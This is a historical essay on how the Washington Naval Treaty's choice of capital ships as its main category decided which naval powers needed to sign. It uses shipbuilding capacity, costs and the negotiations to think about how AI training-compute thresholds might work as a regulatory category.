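# How the choice of warship categories decided which naval powers mattered, and what it suggests for AI compute thresholds

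## Which kinds of warship did navies have in 1921, and how many countries had each?

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was the first agreement in which the leading naval powers limited the size of their fleets. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy negotiated and signed it at the Washington Conference, which ran from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. The treaty capped each country's battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers, and required dozens of finished and half-finished ships to be scrapped. It limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could have, and it did not limit destroyers or submarines.

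The conference met because a new race to build battleships had begun. A U.S. Naval Institute history of the interwar treaties traces the race to the First World War, when Japan's parliament voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers and the U.S. Congress approved the largest naval programme in the country's history. But the war had also raised doubts about battleships. The main British and German fleets met only once, off Jutland in 1916, and fought indecisively, while German submarines devastated Britain's merchant shipping and helped bring the United States into the war. The five governments therefore chose to limit ships that were not obviously the ones that had done the most harm.

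One practical explanation for the choice is that few countries could build a battleship, so few had to agree to a limit on battleships, whereas many could afford a cruiser or a submarine. A count of the countries that had each kind of warship in about 1921 supports this explanation only partly.

### Types of warship

In July 1921 the British House of Commons ordered an official report on the world's main fleets. The order, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 01 July 1921 vol 143 c2491* (1921), names thirteen classes of ship, from battleships to river gunboats. The negotiators in Washington used far fewer. Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, explained in his report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, that the treaty's whole scheme rested on the distinction between capital ships and auxiliary ships. Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers. Auxiliary ships, usually called "auxiliary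 craft" at the conference, included cruisers, destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers.

For ships built later, the treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. Displacement is the weight of water that a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. Navies also call it tonnage, and they measure a fleet by adding up the tonnage of its ships.

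Battleships had the biggest guns and thickest armour of any warship. Admirals expected a battle between them to decide a war at sea, and governments judged one another's naval standing by them. A battlecruiser had guns of similar size but carried less armour so that it could go faster. Both types had grown quickly. In Salmond's lists, the British battlecruiser *Hood* displaced 41,200 tons and the Japanese battleship *Nagato* 33,800, compared with 20,000 for the smallest battleships that the treaty allowed the United States to keep.

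Building ships of this size required specialised heavy industry. Argentina's *Rivadavia*, a typical pre-war battleship, was 181 metres long and displaced 30,600 tons, according to *The Naval Balance 1920*, an amateur's online register of the world's navies (Gogin, 2015). Its armour was 280 millimetres thick along the waterline and 305 on the turrets. To build such a ship, a country needed a slipway (the sloping berth on which a hull is built) that could bear the load, and steelworks that could forge and harden plates a foot thick.

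It also needed a factory for very large guns, and even Britain could not take that for granted. In April 1921 Rear-Admiral Adair, a member of Parliament, asked whether the Royal Gun Factory at Woolwich could make 18-inch guns 75 feet long with its existing plant, and what new plant would cost if it could not. The Admiralty, the ministry that ran the British navy, declined to answer, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 06 April 1921 vol 140 cc249-50* (1921). Building time was another obstacle, since the Admiralty expected its next capital ships to take about three years from the signing of the contract, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 25 May 1921 vol 142 cc121-2* (1921).

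Cruisers were smaller, faster and able to stay at sea for long periods. They scouted for the battle fleet and protected or hunted merchant ships. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, told the conference that a country with a scattered empire needed light cruisers to guard its trade routes. The *Taranaki Daily News* (1921), in *Naval Problem*, reported his argument that such ships had no value in the line of battle but were invaluable for convoys and scouting. Cruisers varied widely in size. China's *Hai Yung*, built in 1898, displaced 2,950 tons, while the Australian *Sydney* of 1913 displaced 6,000. *Sydney* had 6-inch guns and could make 25.5 knots, but its side armour was only 51 millimetres thick. It was about 140 metres long, no longer than many cargo ships, and a good commercial yard with access to turbines and medium guns could build one like it.

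Destroyers were smaller still. They attacked large ships with torpedoes and protected their own fleet from torpedo attack, and during the war they became the main ships used to hunt submarines. The destroyers that Britain completed for Australia in 1919 displaced 1,225 tons each and could reach 36 knots.

A submarine of the period spent most of its time on the surface, where it ran on diesel engines, and switched to electric motors when it dived to attack or escape. According to Gogin's register, Chile's six boats each displaced 364 tons on the surface and had a crew of 22, while the battleship *Rivadavia* needed 1,130 men. A submarine had no thick armour or heavy gun, the two parts of a battleship that were hardest to make. Its difficult components were the engines, batteries and periscopes, which a country could import or make under a foreign firm's licence.

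Aircraft carriers were so new that their purpose was still in doubt. The treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively to carry aircraft. Only Britain had carriers in service in 1921, and the United States and Japan were each preparing their first.

### What each type cost

In August 1923, a member of Parliament asked the Admiralty what the latest ship of each type cost to build and run. The answer, in Hansard's *HC Deb 02 August 1923 vol 167 cc1722-3W* (1923), is the best price list. The last column of the table divides the battleship's price by the price of each other type.

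| Type | Price to build | Yearly cost in full commission | Ships for the price of one battleship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | £7,000,000 | £493,650 | 1 |
| Battlecruiser | £6,450,000 | £453,170 | 1.1 |
| Light cruiser | £1,770,000 | £249,430 | 4.0 |
| Submarine | £430,000 | £41,750 | 16.3 |
| Destroyer | £275,000 | £44,390 | 25.5 |

One battleship therefore cost as much as sixteen submarines or four cruisers. Two years later the Admiralty still put a battleship at £7,000,000, but a light cruiser at £2,000,000 and a submarine at £400,000 (Hansard, *HC Deb 06 August 1925 vol 187 c1572W*, 1925). At those prices, a battleship cost about as much as seventeen submarines or three and a half cruisers. These are British costs from shortly after the conference, and another country's yards might have charged more or less. In 1921 the Admiralty refused to publish its estimate for the capital ships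 it was planning.

Compared with battleships, submarines were less of a bargain to run than to buy. Sixteen of them would have cost about £668,000 a year, a third more than the single battleship, although the Admiralty based its submarine figure on the unusually large "K" class and smaller boats would have cost less. It mattered more to a small navy that it could start with one submarine. For half a million pounds, a government could have a submarine that was dangerous to any ship within range, while a battleship cost fourteen times as much.

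### Builders and owners

By 1921, Brazil, Argentina and Chile all owned modern battleships, though none of them could have built one. *The 'Loose Dreadnoughts'* (Erhart 2019) recounts how Brazil ordered two from British shipbuilders in 1907 and set off a naval race with Argentina and Chile. (A dreadnought was a fast, all-big-gun battleship of the kind Britain introduced in 1906.) Argentina bought its pair from the United States. Chile ordered from Britain, which took over the one ship near completion when the First World War began and sold it back in 1920.

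The figures for owners below come mostly from official returns of the period, which counted ships but not shipyards, so the figures for builders are estimates. They include a country as a builder of a type if its own yards had recently completed a ship of that type or were then working on one, and if no treaty or collapse at home prevented it from building them.

| Type | Countries able to build it, about 1921 | Countries that owned it |
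|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 5, or 6 with Spain | 16 |
| Cruisers | about 8 | about 18 |
| Submarines | 11 | 15 |

Sixteen countries owned capital ships, including the treaty's five signatories. *Experts Have Tentative Plan*, a newspaper report of the early 1920s, lists nine more: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Denmark, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The report describes a plan to extend the treaty's limits to other countries, drafted by naval experts of the League of Nations, the international body founded after the war. The experts set each country's limit to match what it already had, so the list shows which countries owned capital ships. TIME reported that governments meeting in Rome in 1924 to discuss extending the limits considered the same nine countries and Russia. The sixteenth owner was Germany, which still had eight old battleships.

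That total is generous because it includes Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which had only coast-defence ships. These were small and slow but qualified as capital ships by the size of their guns. Without those four countries, the total is twelve. Turkey would add one, for a damaged battlecruiser that had once been German.

The U.S. Naval Institute counted eight great powers with strong fleets in 1914 and five in 1921. All eight had built battleships at home. By 1921 Austria-Hungary no longer existed, and civil war had nearly stopped work in Russia's shipyards. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from building any warship above 10,000 tons. The remaining five were the signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty.

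The table gives Spain only half a place because it is doubtful whether its yard could have produced a battleship without British armour and guns. The yard completed Spain's third small dreadnought in 1921, but British firms supplied the designs and much of the expertise. Observers at the conference saw that such arrangements could weaken the American proposals, which would have stopped the signatories from building warships for other countries. The *Taranaki Daily News* pointed out that the great British shipbuilders had yards in Spain and Norway and could move the work there.

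Cruisers were more widespread, with about eighteen countries owning them. In March 1924 the British Empire had 48, the United States 29, Japan 28, France 16 and Italy 15, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 12 March 1924 vol 170 c2367W* (1924). A British return from the following year, summarised in the newspaper article *Fleets of the World*, adds seven for Russia and eight for Germany. Gogin's register shows cruisers in the navies of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and China. Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Greece, Portugal, Peru and Turkey also had some, most of them old. Eight countries count as cruiser builders. The five signatories, the Netherlands and Spain were building cruisers in 1921, and Germany could replace its old ones within a limit of 6,000 tons. A looser definition could also include Russia, which had unfinished cruisers, or Sweden, which had launched one in 1905, making nine or ten.

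For submarines there is a proper return, which the Admiralty gave to Parliament six months before the conference. Hansard's *HC Deb 27 May 1921 vol 142 c467W* (1921) sets it out by country:

| Country | Submarines built | Building |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 107 | 41 |
| Great Britain, with Australia and Canada | 92 | 8 |
| Italy | 51 | 0 |
| France | 49 | 5 |
| Russia | 36 | 23 |
| Japan | 24 | 15 |
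| Netherlands | 13 | 2 |
| Denmark | 12 | 2 |
| Sweden | 10 | 8 |
| Chile | 6 | 0 |
| Norway | 4 | 2 |
| Spain | 4 | 6 |
| Portugal | 4 | 0 |
| Brazil | 3 | 0 |
| Peru | 2 | 2 |

Four of these fifteen owners, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Portugal, had bought their boats abroad. The other eleven had yards that could build them. Germany would have been a twelfth, and had built more submarines during the war than any other country, but the Treaty of Versailles barred it from having any. The five Washington signatories owned 323 of the 417 boats in the return, so submarines were still mainly a weapon of the large navies. The order books looked different. Sweden had as many submarines under construction as Britain, and Spain had more than France. (The Russian figure deserves little trust: the Admiralty marked 20 of the 23 boats there as uncertain.)

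Sixteen countries owned battleships and fifteen owned submarines, so the counts of owners give little support to the idea that battleships concerned few countries and submarines many. The owners were not all the same countries. Argentina had two dreadnoughts and no submarines, while Peru and Portugal had submarines and no capital ships. Roughly twice as many countries could build a submarine as could build a battleship, and most countries that owned a battleship could not build a replacement themselves. For a treaty about future fleets, the capacity to build matters more than ownership, because a country that could not build battleships could add one only if the government of a country that built them allowed the sale.

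### Who was at Washington

Nine governments sent delegations to the conference: the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and China. The British delegation included representatives of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. According to Salmond, the conference was meant both to limit naval armaments and to settle disputes over the Pacific and the Far East, and the Americans invited Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and China for the second purpose because of their territorial interests in the region. Only the other five sat on the committee that negotiated the naval treaty, which fixed a ratio between their capital-ship fleets.

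The Netherlands and Portugal both had submarines and attended the Washington conference, but took no part in its naval talks. The Dutch had thirteen submarines and two more on the way. Eight other countries with submarines did not attend the conference. They included Russia, which the Americans did not invite, and Sweden and Spain, which together had fourteen submarines under construction.

The American plan asked for limits on auxiliary craft as well as battleships, and the same five governments were to agree to both. So the organisers probably didn't simply decide to regulate battleships and then invite the countries that built them. The Americans evidently thought that agreement among the five would be enough for submarines too. At least one delegate, the former French prime minister René Viviani, disagreed. On his return to Paris in December 1921, he said that the submarine question needed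 the help of all the nations interested in it, including Germany. By then the conference was already in difficulty over Britain's proposal to abolish submarines.

Lawmakers who want to regulate artificial intelligence face a similar choice about what to count, and several have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, by running it over large amounts of data. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. For a common type of language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and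 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on legal duties. In the European Union's rules, the threshold for the strictest duties is 10²⁵ FLOP. Very large training runs are expensive and need many specialised chips, much as battleships needed armour plate and heavy guns. The question is whether a rule that applies only to such runs would also need the cooperation of only a few developers and governments, and how much of what matters would happen below the threshold.

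## Why were five signatures enough to limit battleships?

Two much larger conferences had already failed to limit armaments. Twenty-six states met at The Hague in 1899 and forty-four in 1907, but on armaments each conference produced only a resolution urging governments to study the subject. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, recalled both failures when he opened the Washington Conference on 12 November 1921. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he reminded the delegates that the German government had been "absolutely opposed" to discussing disarmament in 1907. Germany had since lost the war and nearly all its modern ships. Hughes said that the power to act now lay with a small group of nations, all of them represented in the room.

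Hughes also said that President Warren Harding would have liked to invite every power to discuss armaments, but had kept to the principal wartime allies because they "control in the main the armament of the world". Hughes was speaking of armaments in general and had not yet mentioned battleships.

### Hughes's proposal

Hughes then surprised the delegates by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap or stop building, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts. The United States would scrap fifteen older battleships and fifteen capital ships under construction, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Britain would cancel four new ships of the *Hood* type and scrap many of its older ones. Japan would abandon plans for eight ships and scrap ten old ones, along with seven that it had launched, begun or gathered material for. Together,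 the three countries would give up about 1,878,000 tons, counting unfinished ships at their full size. None of them would start another capital ship for ten years, a pause Hughes called a "naval holiday".

To limit whole navies, Hughes needed a way to compare fleets of very different ships. His naval experts had advised that the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) was a fair measure of a navy's strength. His proposal therefore fixed each country's capital ships and allowed it other ships in proportion.

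| Tonnage limits in Hughes's proposal | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, once replacement began | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 450,000 | 450,000 | 270,000 |
| Submarines | 90,000 | 90,000 | 54,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 80,000 | 80,000 | 48,000 |

Japan's limit is 60 per cent of the American one in every row, so accepting the whole plan would have meant accepting the battleship ratio for submarines as well. The Americans proposed no limit on naval aircraft. They thought a limit impractical because a country could readily adapt some commercial aircraft for naval use.

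All three battle fleets were to shrink, but their relative sizes would roughly match the navies' existing strength, including ships still under construction. Salmond observed that the conference could have based the limits on each country's need for naval defence, which would probably have given Britain a larger fleet than the United States, or on ability to pay, which would have given the United States the larger one. Existing strength had the advantage that naval officers could check it against a list of ships, though they still had to decide what to do about the unfinished ones.

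### Three powers, then five

Hughes gave figures only for the United States, Britain and Japan. He proposed to deal with France and Italy later because of the war's effects on their navies. The French delegation resented this, and the conference had already begun badly for them. According to *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*, a study of French naval development, Prime Minister Aristide Briand found no place at the great powers' table and sat among the British dominions.

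On 5 December the French ambassador, Jules Jusserand, told Hughes that Viviani wanted to join the three-power conversations. Viviani feared that the others would settle some principle that would count against France when its turn came. Hughes replied that the United States, Britain and Japan were "in a position to continue competitive building", while the war had left France in a different situation. He added that nothing could be done unless those three agreed on a ratio. Hughes recorded the exchange in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921).

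Japan was the hardest of the three to satisfy. Its navy wanted 70 per cent of American capital-ship strength. In November newspapers quoted Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, as asking for slightly more than 60 per cent overall and perhaps for near-equality in purely defensive types. Hughes responded with a telegram, the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, telling the ambassador to do his utmost to dissuade the Japanese government from changing the ratio. Officers from the three navies compared their calculations and found no important difference in the figures, but they disagreed about whether to count ships under construction. The Americans insisted on counting their fifteen, which raised their total and so lowered the percentage Japan could claim on the basis of existing strength.

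Japan accepted 60 per cent in December, but Kato pleaded to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had put on the scrap list. The Americans consented after a long meeting on 13 December, according to the newspaper cable *Disarmament*. Japan gave up the older *Settsu* in exchange. The United States and Britain each wanted something to balance the *Mutsu*, so the United States would complete two of its unfinished battleships and scrap two old ones, and Britain would build two new ships and scrap four. These changes raised the long-term limits from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan.

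Japan also gained an agreement among the three governments to build no new fortifications or naval bases in a large part of the Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. John Maurer, a historian at the U.S. Naval War College, argues in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller battle fleet. The agreement on battleships therefore depended on concessions about bases.

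The Spectator (1921) reported that the three powers settled their ratio of 5:5:3 on 15 December. The next day the French delegates claimed the right to build ten 35,000-ton battleships during the naval holiday. That total of 350,000 tons exceeded Japan's new limit and was twice what the Americans had in mind for France. The Spectator could not tell whether the claim was purely formal. The Hokitika Guardian's *France's Big Naval Proposal* (1921) cited French sources who said that France only wanted the right to match Japan and never meant to build so many ships. Others at the conference wanted a definite figure, with no private understanding about how much of it France would use.

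Hughes appealed directly to Briand in a letter of 16 December, which Briand received as he was setting out for London. Hughes told him that Italy wanted to reduce its capital ships as far as possible and would cause no difficulty once France agreed, so France's attitude would decide whether the whole effort succeeded. The Morning Oregonian's *Notes by Which Mr. Hughes Brought France Back in Line Are Published* (1921) printed the letter and Briand's reply in full.

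France had seven dreadnoughts, totalling about 164,500 tons. If it reduced them in the same proportion as the United States was reducing its own, it would have 102,000 tons left. Hughes instead offered 175,000 tons, which would let France keep all seven and add to them. Without a treaty, he wrote, the United States and Britain would each soon have more than a million tons of capital ships, over six times as much as France. With the treaty, each would have three times as much, which would double France's relative strength without its having to build a ship.

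Briand gave way on 18 December. He wrote that he had instructed his delegates to accept Hughes's figure for capital ships, which he described as ships for attack and the most costly. His one condition was that France would not accept corresponding cuts in light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines.

The treaty the five governments signed on 6 February 1922 set the following limits. They applied to the fleet each country would have after replacing its old ships, which would take until 1942. Until then, each country could keep the ships the treaty listed by name.

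| Country | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Tonnage kept in 1922 | Long-term limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Some sources give the last figure as 1.75 instead of 1.67. Both figures represent 175,000 tons. The 1.67 comes from counting the treaty's limit of 525,000 tons for the two largest navies as 5, since 5 × 175/525 is 1.67. The 1.75 comes from the 500,000 tons Hughes had first proposed for them, since 5 × 175/500 is 1.75. Hughes's original totals still appear in accounts of the treaty. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a slide presentation, lists the limits as 500,000, 300,000 and 175,000 tons.

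France and Italy gave up less than the other three. According to Salmond, neither had to scrap any ships at the outset, and both could start new ones in 1927, four years before the others could begin their regular replacements. They could also divide their tonnage among any number of ships. Aircraft carriers were the only auxiliary class whose total tonnage the treaty limited. France and Italy were each allowed 60,000 tons of them, compared with 135,000 each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. Relative to the other three, this was a larger allowance than they received in battleships.

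Hughes had told Briand that the agreement depended on France. Maurer considers the French threat empty. France was rebuilding after the war, could not afford to match Japan's battle fleet and had no large programme under way. If the French had walked out, he argues, the United States, Britain and Japan would most likely still have made an agreement, because only a huge and improbable French building effort could have upset their ratio. His reasoning seems sound for the 1920s, although without France, Italy would also have had little reason to accept a limit. The agreement needed the signatures of the three countries that were building. The French and Italian signatures kept a rivalry in the Mediterranean from disturbing it later.

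### How the treaty reached countries that had not signed

Almost every shipyard that could build a battleship was in the territory of one of the five signatories. By restricting what their own shipbuilders and navies could supply, the five could also restrict the fleets of countries such as Brazil, Argentina and Chile without asking them. If they hadn't restricted supply, the agreement could have failed, because other countries could have bought the ships that the five were giving up or ordered bigger ones.

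Hughes had at first proposed barring signatories from building warships of any class for foreign navies, handing them over or acquiring them from abroad. The final text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed construction for foreign customers but set conditions in four articles.

Article XV applied the treaty's limits on size and guns to ships that signatories' yards built for countries outside the treaty. A British or American firm could sell Argentina a battleship, but not one of more than 35,000 tons or with guns above 16 inches. An exported cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches. The rule for aircraft carriers was stricter for these customers than for the signatories, which could each build two of up to 33,000 tons but could export none above 27,000.

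Under Article XVI, a government whose yards took such an order had to promptly give the other signatories the dates when the contract was signed and work on the keel began. It also had to report the ship's displacement and main dimensions. All five governments would therefore know about a foreign country's new battleship years before it was finished.

Article XVII barred a signatory at war from taking over a warship that its yards were building for another country, or had finished but not delivered. Britain had done this to Chile in 1914. Without the rule, a government could have encouraged foreign orders in peacetime and counted on seizing the ships in an emergency.

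Article XVIII prohibited signatories from giving, selling or otherwise transferring any warship to a foreign navy. This mattered in 1922 because the three largest navies were about to discard dozens of battleships, some of them better than anything in South America. The article also ruled out deals like Britain's sale of a battleship back to Chile two years earlier. The treaty did not take effect until the last ratifications arrived in August 1923. The conference passed a separate resolution to cover ship sales in the meantime, which the U.S. Naval War College (1921) lists among the conference's decisions.

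Outsiders had more freedom than the signatories in one respect, because Article XV limited the size of each exported battleship but not how many a customer could order. A sufficiently rich country could have bought five 35,000-ton battleships from British yards without breaking any rule, since the treaty's ratio and tonnage totals applied only to signatories. The treaty also did not limit battleships that a non-signatory built for itself, but this hardly mattered in 1922 because no outsider could build one unaided.

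### Why the governments chose battleships

The shortage of builders helps explain why a limit on battleships could work with so few signatures, but the order of events suggests that Hughes did not choose battleships for that reason. The Americans chose Britain, France, Italy and Japan because they were victors of the war, and approached their governments in July 1921, four months before Hughes presented his plan.

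The battleship race explains the category better. According to Maurer, each of the three largest navies was reacting to the others. The United States had begun its programme in 1916 to build a fleet equal to any other, and by 1921 its navy also wanted a large margin over Japan for a possible war across the Pacific. Japan planned its eight battleships and eight battlecruisers to defeat an American fleet sent against it. Britain had stopped building capital ships after the war, hoping the Americans would slow down too. When they did not, the British government reluctantly decided during the winter of 1920–21 to start again. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, worried that if Japan and the United States built against each other, one of their fleets might eventually be used against Britain.

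Hughes likewise told the conference that competition in naval programmes was the core of the difficulty, and that if the three countries finished their present capital ships, rivals would build more to match them. Battleships also accounted for most of the money the governments hoped to save.

Still, the choice of battleships affected how much each of the five powers mattered. It put Japan in the first round of bargaining and France in the second. The Morning Oregonian roughly estimated that France then had 42,000 tons of submarines, built or under construction, and Japan had 32,000. If Hughes had measured naval strength by submarines, France would have had a good claim to negotiate before Japan, and a French threat to walk out would have been harder to dismiss.

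The argument so far assumes that the treaty made a difference, which the political scientist Bruce Berkowitz doubts. In *Calculated Risks* (1987), as Maurer summarises the book, he argues that the three governments would have limited their building anyway because voters and legislatures would not have paid for a race. The treaty, he writes, "may have been, in reality, irrelevant". The strategist Colin Gray similarly thinks that arms control in general can be effective only when countries do not really need it. If they are right, needing only five signatures was not much of an achievement, because building would have been limited nearly as much without a treaty.

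Maurer replies that agreement was far from inevitable, since earlier attempts had failed. Lloyd George pressed the Americans for a naval agreement at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919 and threatened to withhold support for the League of Nations, without success. Lord Grey, a former foreign secretary, led a special mission to Washington later that year, which also failed. Lloyd George then declined to attend the Washington Conference, although several colleagues urged him to go. Maurer takes this as a sign that he expected little from it, since a politician so fond of publicity would hardly have missed a likely success.

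The Americans were not confident either. A month before the conference, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of their delegates, wrote in his diary that he did not for a moment believe Britain or Japan would accept the offer. Harding told a journalist that if the others refused, the United States would join the race in earnest. The proposal was partly meant to win over Congress, because a foreign refusal would have discredited American opponents of a big navy.

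Maurer also shows that the governments might have agreed to a very different treaty. The General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the U.S. Navy, wanted to finish the 1916 programme and cap the United States and Britain at a million tons each and Japan at 600,000. British planners assumed that the Americans would complete the ships they had begun, and expected to build at least eight of their own. The Japanese navy had prepared for several possible outcomes, including a reduced programme of eight battleships and four or six battlecruisers. A treaty based on any of these plans would have used the same category and the same five signatories, but allowed a large increase in battleships.

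Time was short as well. Maurer estimates that after another year of work, several of the American ships would have been more than half built and two new Japanese battleships would have been due for completion. The quarrel over the *Mutsu* had shown how hard it was to give up a nearly finished ship.

The evidence favours Maurer on the terms of the treaty, but it is closer to Berkowitz than Maurer allows on whether the race would have continued at full speed. Maurer concedes that by the summer of 1921 all three governments wanted relief from the expense and that some kind of limit was likely. Harding's need to win over Congress also suggests that money for the 1916 programme was not secure. Building would probably have slowed even without a treaty. But a legislature that cuts next year's budget doesn't usually have half-finished battleships sunk, and a budget cut doesn't assure a rival that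 the money won't return the year after.

Berkowitz also objects that arms treaties resemble price controls. They hold down what governments measure, but the underlying pressure comes out somewhere else. Maurer grants that competition moved into cruisers and submarines after 1922, but answers that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been.

### Germany and the *Deutschland*

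Five signatures were enough only while other countries were unable to build battleships. Germany was the first serious exception. The Treaty of Versailles allowed it to replace its old battleships with ships of up to 10,000 tons, which the Allies expected to be slow coastal defence ships. In 1929 the German navy began work on the *Deutschland*, officially a 10,000-ton ship but actually somewhat heavier. It carried six 11-inch guns, and its diesel engines gave it a very long range. It could outgun any cruiser and, at about 28 knots, outrun nearly every battleship. Germany built two more.

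Under the Washington definition, any new warship with a gun of more than 8 inches was a capital ship, whatever its size. A signatory that built a ship like Germany's *Deutschland* would have had to count it against its battleship tonnage, but Germany had not signed the treaty and had no tonnage limit under it. The German navy reportedly offered to halt the first ship in return for joining the Washington system with a limit of 125,000 tons, but France refused to reopen the terms of Versailles.

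The problem was most pressing for France, whose cruisers were too weak to fight the German ships and whose battleships were too slow to catch them. France responded in 1932 by starting work on the *Dunkerque*, a fast battleship of 26,500 tons with eight 13-inch guns. The treaty allowed this, since it had let France start new capital ships from 1927 and France had not yet done so. But Italy had the same limit as France and did not intend to fall behind.

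France and Italy had already tried to settle their naval rivalry between themselves, but found that they needed Japan's agreement. In August 1931 the American diplomat Marriner (1931) sent Washington a French memorandum on the negotiations, which had started from a draft of 1 March. According to the memorandum, the draft's terms on capital ships could not be reconciled with Japan's reading of the Washington treaty. France and Italy could change their battleship limits only with the consent of the other signatories, none of whom had to worry about the *Deutschland* in the Mediterranean or the North Sea as France did.

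In 1934 Italy announced two battleships of 35,000 tons, the largest size that the treaty permitted. *The Chargé in France (Marriner) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from that July, reports a conversation with the French navy minister, François Piétri, shortly before he left for naval talks in London. Piétri said that he had authorised no ship of that size and that France did not need one. In principle, the treaty provided for a case like this. Under Article XXI, any signatory that thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call the other four to a conference, but the treaty gave them no means of bringing in the country that had caused the change.

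The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935 allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's naval tonnage, with a higher proportion for submarines. Britain negotiated it without France or Italy, although the agreement set aside the naval limits that the Allies had jointly imposed on Germany in 1919. Thirty-five per cent of Britain's 525,000 tons of capital ships was 183,750 tons, nearly 9,000 more than the Washington treaty allowed France. In October 1935 France began building the *Richelieu*, its first battleship of 35,000 tons.

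## Why did Britain's proposal to abolish submarines fail?

On 22 December 1921, four days after Briand accepted the battleship ratio but refused matching cuts in smaller ships, Britain proposed that all five powers give up submarines. Lord Lee of Fareham, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the British navy), offered to scrap about 80,000 tons of British submarines and disband their crews if the others did the same. The conference's naval committee debated the proposal from 22 to 24 December, and none of the other four governments supported it.

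### How Britain came to propose a ban

Britain had favoured abolition at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919. According to the Naval Submarine League, American naval planners then defended the submarine as a legitimate weapon but were willing to accept a universal ban. By 1921 they had changed their minds. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* describes one American proposal for abolition, which Captain F. H. Schofield drafted before the conference. He argued that a ban would barely alter the relative strength of the navies and would spare them the cost of extra ships to hunt submarines.

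His colleagues gave the idea little attention. Captain H. H. Bemis, of the navy's submarine section, opposed a ban chiefly because he thought it impossible to achieve. He wrote that a treaty was a "scrap of paper" to a nation fighting for its life. He also suspected Britain of wanting to outlaw a weapon that challenged its supremacy at sea. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, wrote that submarines would be most valuable to the United States against the two island empires, Britain and Japan. Bootsma notes in *Nederland op de conferentie van Washington, 1921-1922* that the provisional agenda the Americans sent out in August 1921 provided for rules on the use of submarines but not for their abolition.

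The British began cautiously. On 15 November Balfour told the conference that Hughes's limit of 90,000 tons each for Britain and the United States was too high, and that the powers might forbid the largest boats. He thought that abolishing submarines entirely might be impossible or even undesirable. The British naval experts then suggested halving the American figures. Captain Sinclair Cannon, of Roosevelt's staff, advised against even that. He thought submarines were essential to defending the American islands in the Pacific, and that the mere existence of foreign submarines might keep Britain from going to war.

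By 19 December Hughes and Roosevelt knew that Britain would propose a complete ban on submarines, and agreed that this was foolish. Lee had told Roosevelt that the British would not leave the conference if the proposal was defeated. According to Douglas, the British believed they could eventually get rid of the submarine if they kept pressing. Britain's willingness to stay and try again later made the proposal easy to refuse. Hughes had been able to warn Briand that a French refusal would wreck the battleship agreement, but Lee assured the committee in his opening speech that Britain would keep to that agreement whatever happened to submarines.

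### How large the submarine fleets were

The delegates disagreed on how many tons of submarines each country had. Lee and Hughes read out different figures on 22 December, according to the Press Association's *Submarines* (1921), a cable to New Zealand newspapers. In February 1922 Leo Amery, a junior minister at the Admiralty, gave the House of Commons a third set, printed in UK Parliament's *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage*.

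| Country | Lee, December 1921 | Hughes, December 1921 | Amery, February 1922 | Part of Amery's total still under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83,500 | 95,000 | 94,600 | 40,808 |
| British Empire | 80,500 | 82,464 | 80,476 | 10,100 |
| Japan | 32,200 | 31,400 | 32,219 | 22,165 |
| France | 28,360 | 42,850 | 30,873 | 0 |
| Italy | 18,250 | 20,228 | 20,257 | 2,616 |

Part of the trouble was that a submarine has a larger displacement submerged than on the surface, because it dives by letting water into its tanks. Balfour pointed out on 24 December that the navies used different systems of measurement, and the committee appointed two experts from each delegation to work out a standard ton.

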